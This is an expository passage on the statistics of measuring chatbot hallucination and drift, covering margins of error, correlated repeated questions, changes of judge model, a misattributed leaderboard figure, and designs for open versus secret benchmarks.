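*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early measurement of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

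Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that much of the apparent decline was a change in habits and format. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the raw text from running even when the code was correct. All the numbers in the test were also prime, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would appear to get much worse. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou added an equal number of composite numbers, the drop in accuracy between the two versions was from 84% to 51%. The June version was close to chance on this test, but the March version had been well above it, so some of the decline was real.

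More recent leaderboards show that a minor update can affect factual reliability too. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate (wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct) of 22% for one release of Grok 4.20 and 17% for its "v2". Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which has a margin of error of about two points. No listed model answered more than 57% of the 6,000 questions correctly, so each rate is based on at least 2,580 questions. These two releases had different names, but if a service made the same change silently, its users would see only that the chatbot had become more cautious.

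Some changes affect the warning attached to an answer more than the answer itself. Norman and colleagues report that ChatGPT used to advise people who asked about voting to check with their local election agency, and that by April 2025 GPT-4o no longer did. An audit that records only whether the voting date is right would miss this change. Norman and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers only statements made without qualifying language, so a wrong date could count as one once the warning is gone.

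Companies also withdraw models, including the ones that testers use as judges. AA-Omniscience had three graders in its first nine months. After Google retired the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and later to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the second change, made in August together with changes to three other tests, moved most models by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index. This is weak evidence that hallucination scores stayed stable, because hallucination made up only 4% of the index at the time. A ten-point shift in a model's guessing rate would have moved the index by 0.4 points.

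### How large a difference is real?

Even if nothing about the model or the judge changes, a score from a limited number of questions is uncertain. If a model is wrong on a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

HalluHard has 950 opening questions. An error rate of 30% on that many questions has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 950), or 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate on questions of this kind is probably between 27% and 33%.

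When two models answer different questions, the uncertainties in their scores add up in the comparison. Suppose one model is wrong on 30% and another on 27%. With a separate set of 950 questions for each, the margin of error on the three-point gap is 4.1 points, so the models could be equally good. If they answer the same 950 questions, both will get most of the hard ones wrong, and only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the margin shrinks to 2.0 points, and the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

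The published scores on AA-Omniscience v1.1 also need care. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are two points apart, but the margin of error on that difference is about four points if their scores are treated as separate samples of 3,000 questions, so their order could be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is less likely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 3.5 points. Comparing the models question by question would narrow both margins, but it requires the grade for every answer as well as the totals.

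### Asking the same questions again

Repeating questions produces many more answers but much less new information. Full Fact's 22 daily questions add up to 1,540 answers per chatbot over ten weeks. A chatbot that has the wrong asylum payment on Monday will probably have it wrong on Tuesday, so Tuesday's answer adds little. If a tester asks *n* questions *m* times each, and *r* is the correlation between two verdicts on the same question, the answers are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

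nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

A repeat is as informative as a new question when *r* = 0 and adds nothing when *r* = 1. The table uses two illustrative values for a set of 22 questions.

| Times each question is asked | Answers | Worth, if r = 0.8 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 44 | 24 | 34 |
| 10 | 220 | 27 | 59 |
| 70 | 1,540 | 27 | 71 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the last 60 days add the equivalent of about half an independent answer. However long the test runs, the effective total can't exceed n / r, or 27.5 independent answers. An error rate of 30% would have a margin of error of 17 percentage points, but a tester who mistook the 1,540 answers for independent ones would report a margin of 2.3 points.

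Claims from the same conversation are also correlated. HalluHard checks up to five claims in each of three answers per conversation, so 100 conversations on a topic can yield 1,500 claims. If the correlation between claims in a conversation were 0.2, these would provide as much information as about 395 independent claims, and the margin of error on a rate near 30% would be 4.5 percentage points instead of 2.3.

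Daily repetition is much better at detecting drift. The uncertainty in the overall error rate has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p) × [r / n + (1 − r) / (nm)]

The term r / n comes from the choice of questions and can be reduced only by adding more of them. Repeats reduce the other term, which comes from variation between runs. When a tester compares a chatbot with itself on the same list, the effect of the choice of questions largely cancels out. If Full Fact compared the first 35 days with the last 35, it could detect a change of about two points in the error rate, assuming that the day-to-day variation is random. The same data can therefore measure a chatbot's change on these 22 questions fairly precisely, even though its error rate on British civic questions in general remains very uncertain.

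### Two rates for Gemini 4 Carbon

Two published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon show how many details a reader needs before comparing results. The trade news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, while Artificial Analysis gives 11%.

Both figures are for v1.1, so a change of version doesn't explain the gap. Regrading probably doesn't either, because the only regrade listed for November in the Artificial Analysis version history concerns a physics test.

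The 11% rate is for Carbon at high effort, and the model's low or medium setting could in principle produce a lower one. But Artificial Analysis ranks each setting it displays separately, and its three lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, 11% for Carbon at high effort and 14% for Command A+. A lower-effort Carbon entry with a rate of 4.2% would have ranked second.

The gap between 11% and 4.2% is also too large to be due to chance. Carbon did not answer about 1,230 of the 3,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 11%, about 135 of these were wrong answers, compared with about 52 at 4.2%. The margin of error on the 11% is just under two percentage points.

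The most likely explanation is that Voss attached Argon's rate to Carbon. The 4.2% figure rounds to Argon's 4%, and Voss calls it the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Argon would meet that condition with a net score of about 43 or more, which is possible because the third-highest score on the list was 46. If Argon scored lower, Carbon would have the lowest rate in that group, but its rate would still be 11%. Artificial Analysis rounds its published rates, so the mix-up remains an inference.

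The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) mistakenly calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score of 54. That score also rewards correct answers. Argon makes up answers less often than Carbon, but Carbon scores higher partly because it answers more questions correctly.

Leaderboards can contain errors. The results for Claude 4.1 Opus at the launch of AA-Omniscience imply a guessing rate of nearly 50%, but a later copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists its rate as 0%. If the model had stopped giving wrong answers, its net score would have risen to equal its accuracy. It seems more likely that a missing value was displayed as zero, but confirming this would require the saved answers.

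### The case for open, repeatable tests

Norman and colleagues argue that anyone should be able to run a hallucination benchmark and inspect its questions, code and scores. Developers could then test their models privately while they build them. Without such a test, they have an incentive to submit many versions to a public leaderboard and keep the one that scores best, even if it does so by chance. In 2015, one research team submitted 200 models to a competition, more than all the other entrants combined, and claimed a 10.2% relative improvement over the best previous result.

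Openness would also let specialists correct and extend the questions. Norman and colleagues consider this essential because researchers without medical or political expertise don't know what to ask, and they found that involving experts late made their own measurements less valid. But expertise is expensive, which can keep tests small and their results imprecise. Their case study had 64 questions, and a test of that size would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points at an error rate of 30%.

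Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, take nearly the opposite position. They consider leaks the most serious problem in testing, and would treat questions as leaked as soon as someone posts them online or sends them to a model over the internet. They argue that testers who can't have both reproducible results and protection from leaks should give up reproducibility. They want the procedure to be repeatable, with new tasks each time. In a competition, independent teams attempt the same new task during the same period, which keeps the comparison fair within each round. To draw conclusions across rounds, they recommend pooling the results of many evaluations, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

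Most of them work for Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, but they also report evidence that suggests reuse is less harmful. When researchers wrote new test images for ImageNet, a heavily reused image-recognition benchmark, the ranking of models hardly changed. Kaggle's public leaderboards also predicted the rankings on hidden data well, even with thousands of teams competing. This evidence weakens the worry about repeated submissions, but it applies less to language models, because the older image models learned from a fixed training set, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test itself.

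Keeping test tasks secret can prevent leaks, but it also makes changes in scores harder to interpret. The day before Google presented Carbon, Artificial Analysis overhauled its Intelligence Index, and Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models themselves hadn't changed, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. The new index relies more on secret tasks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those models had been overfitted to public tests or whether the new tasks suit their rivals.

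### Keeping some things fixed

Testers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by saving the answers from each live round. If they keep the full replies, settings, dates and verdicts, they have a stored-answer set that a new judge can score years later. Rescoring separates the effect of changing the judge from the effect of changing the model. Suppose last year's model had an error rate of 12% under the old judge, and its successor has 8% under a new one. If the new judge rescores the old replies and finds 9%, only one point of the four-point improvement came from the model. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on its physics test in November after improving the grading. However, an archive can't show how a withdrawn model would have answered a new question.

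Publishing the archive immediately would leak the questions, but testers can release each round when they retire it. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original AA-Omniscience questions, then dropped them all from v1.1. Outsiders can check retired questions for faulty reference answers and biased grading, though too late to correct decisions based on the original scores.

Another design keeps a core of questions and replaces the rest each round. The core links the rounds and can also reveal whether its questions have leaked. If a model gains eight points on the core and two on the new questions, memorisation is a likely reason. The core has to be fairly large to detect small differences between models. If two models differ on 10% of the questions, the smallest detectable gap between them is about 3.6 points with a core of 300 questions and about 2.0 points with a core of 1,000.

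AA-Omniscience v1.1 has a similar safeguard, since its questions are split into a public part and a private part. Artificial Analysis reports that across 86 models at its launch in October 2026, scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. If later models score several points higher on the public part, that will suggest a leak. The comparison would miss a leak that raised both scores equally.

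Running old and new models on the same questions, in the same week and with the same judge, gives the cleanest comparison. Artificial Analysis did this when it revised AA-Omniscience and published each model's score on both versions. Most models scored lower on the harder v1.1, and without both scores a reader might have concluded that the models had got worse.

Side-by-side tests require the old model to still be available, which favours models with downloadable weights because a tester can keep a copy and run it unchanged for years. Artificial Analysis uses one such model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the fixed point of its scale for a test of office work. For a different test, it chose an open Qwen3 model to play the customer because the same copy would remain available and the firm could control its settings.

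Testers can also use a frozen model to measure how the difficulty of the questions changes. If it scores 40% on last year's set and 35% on this year's, the new set is about five points harder for that model. The tester can't simply add five points to every other model's score, because questions that are harder for a weak model may not be harder for a strong one. The test therefore needs several frozen models of different ability. Questions about recent events need separate treatment, since a frozen model will do worse on them every year as its knowledge goes out of date.
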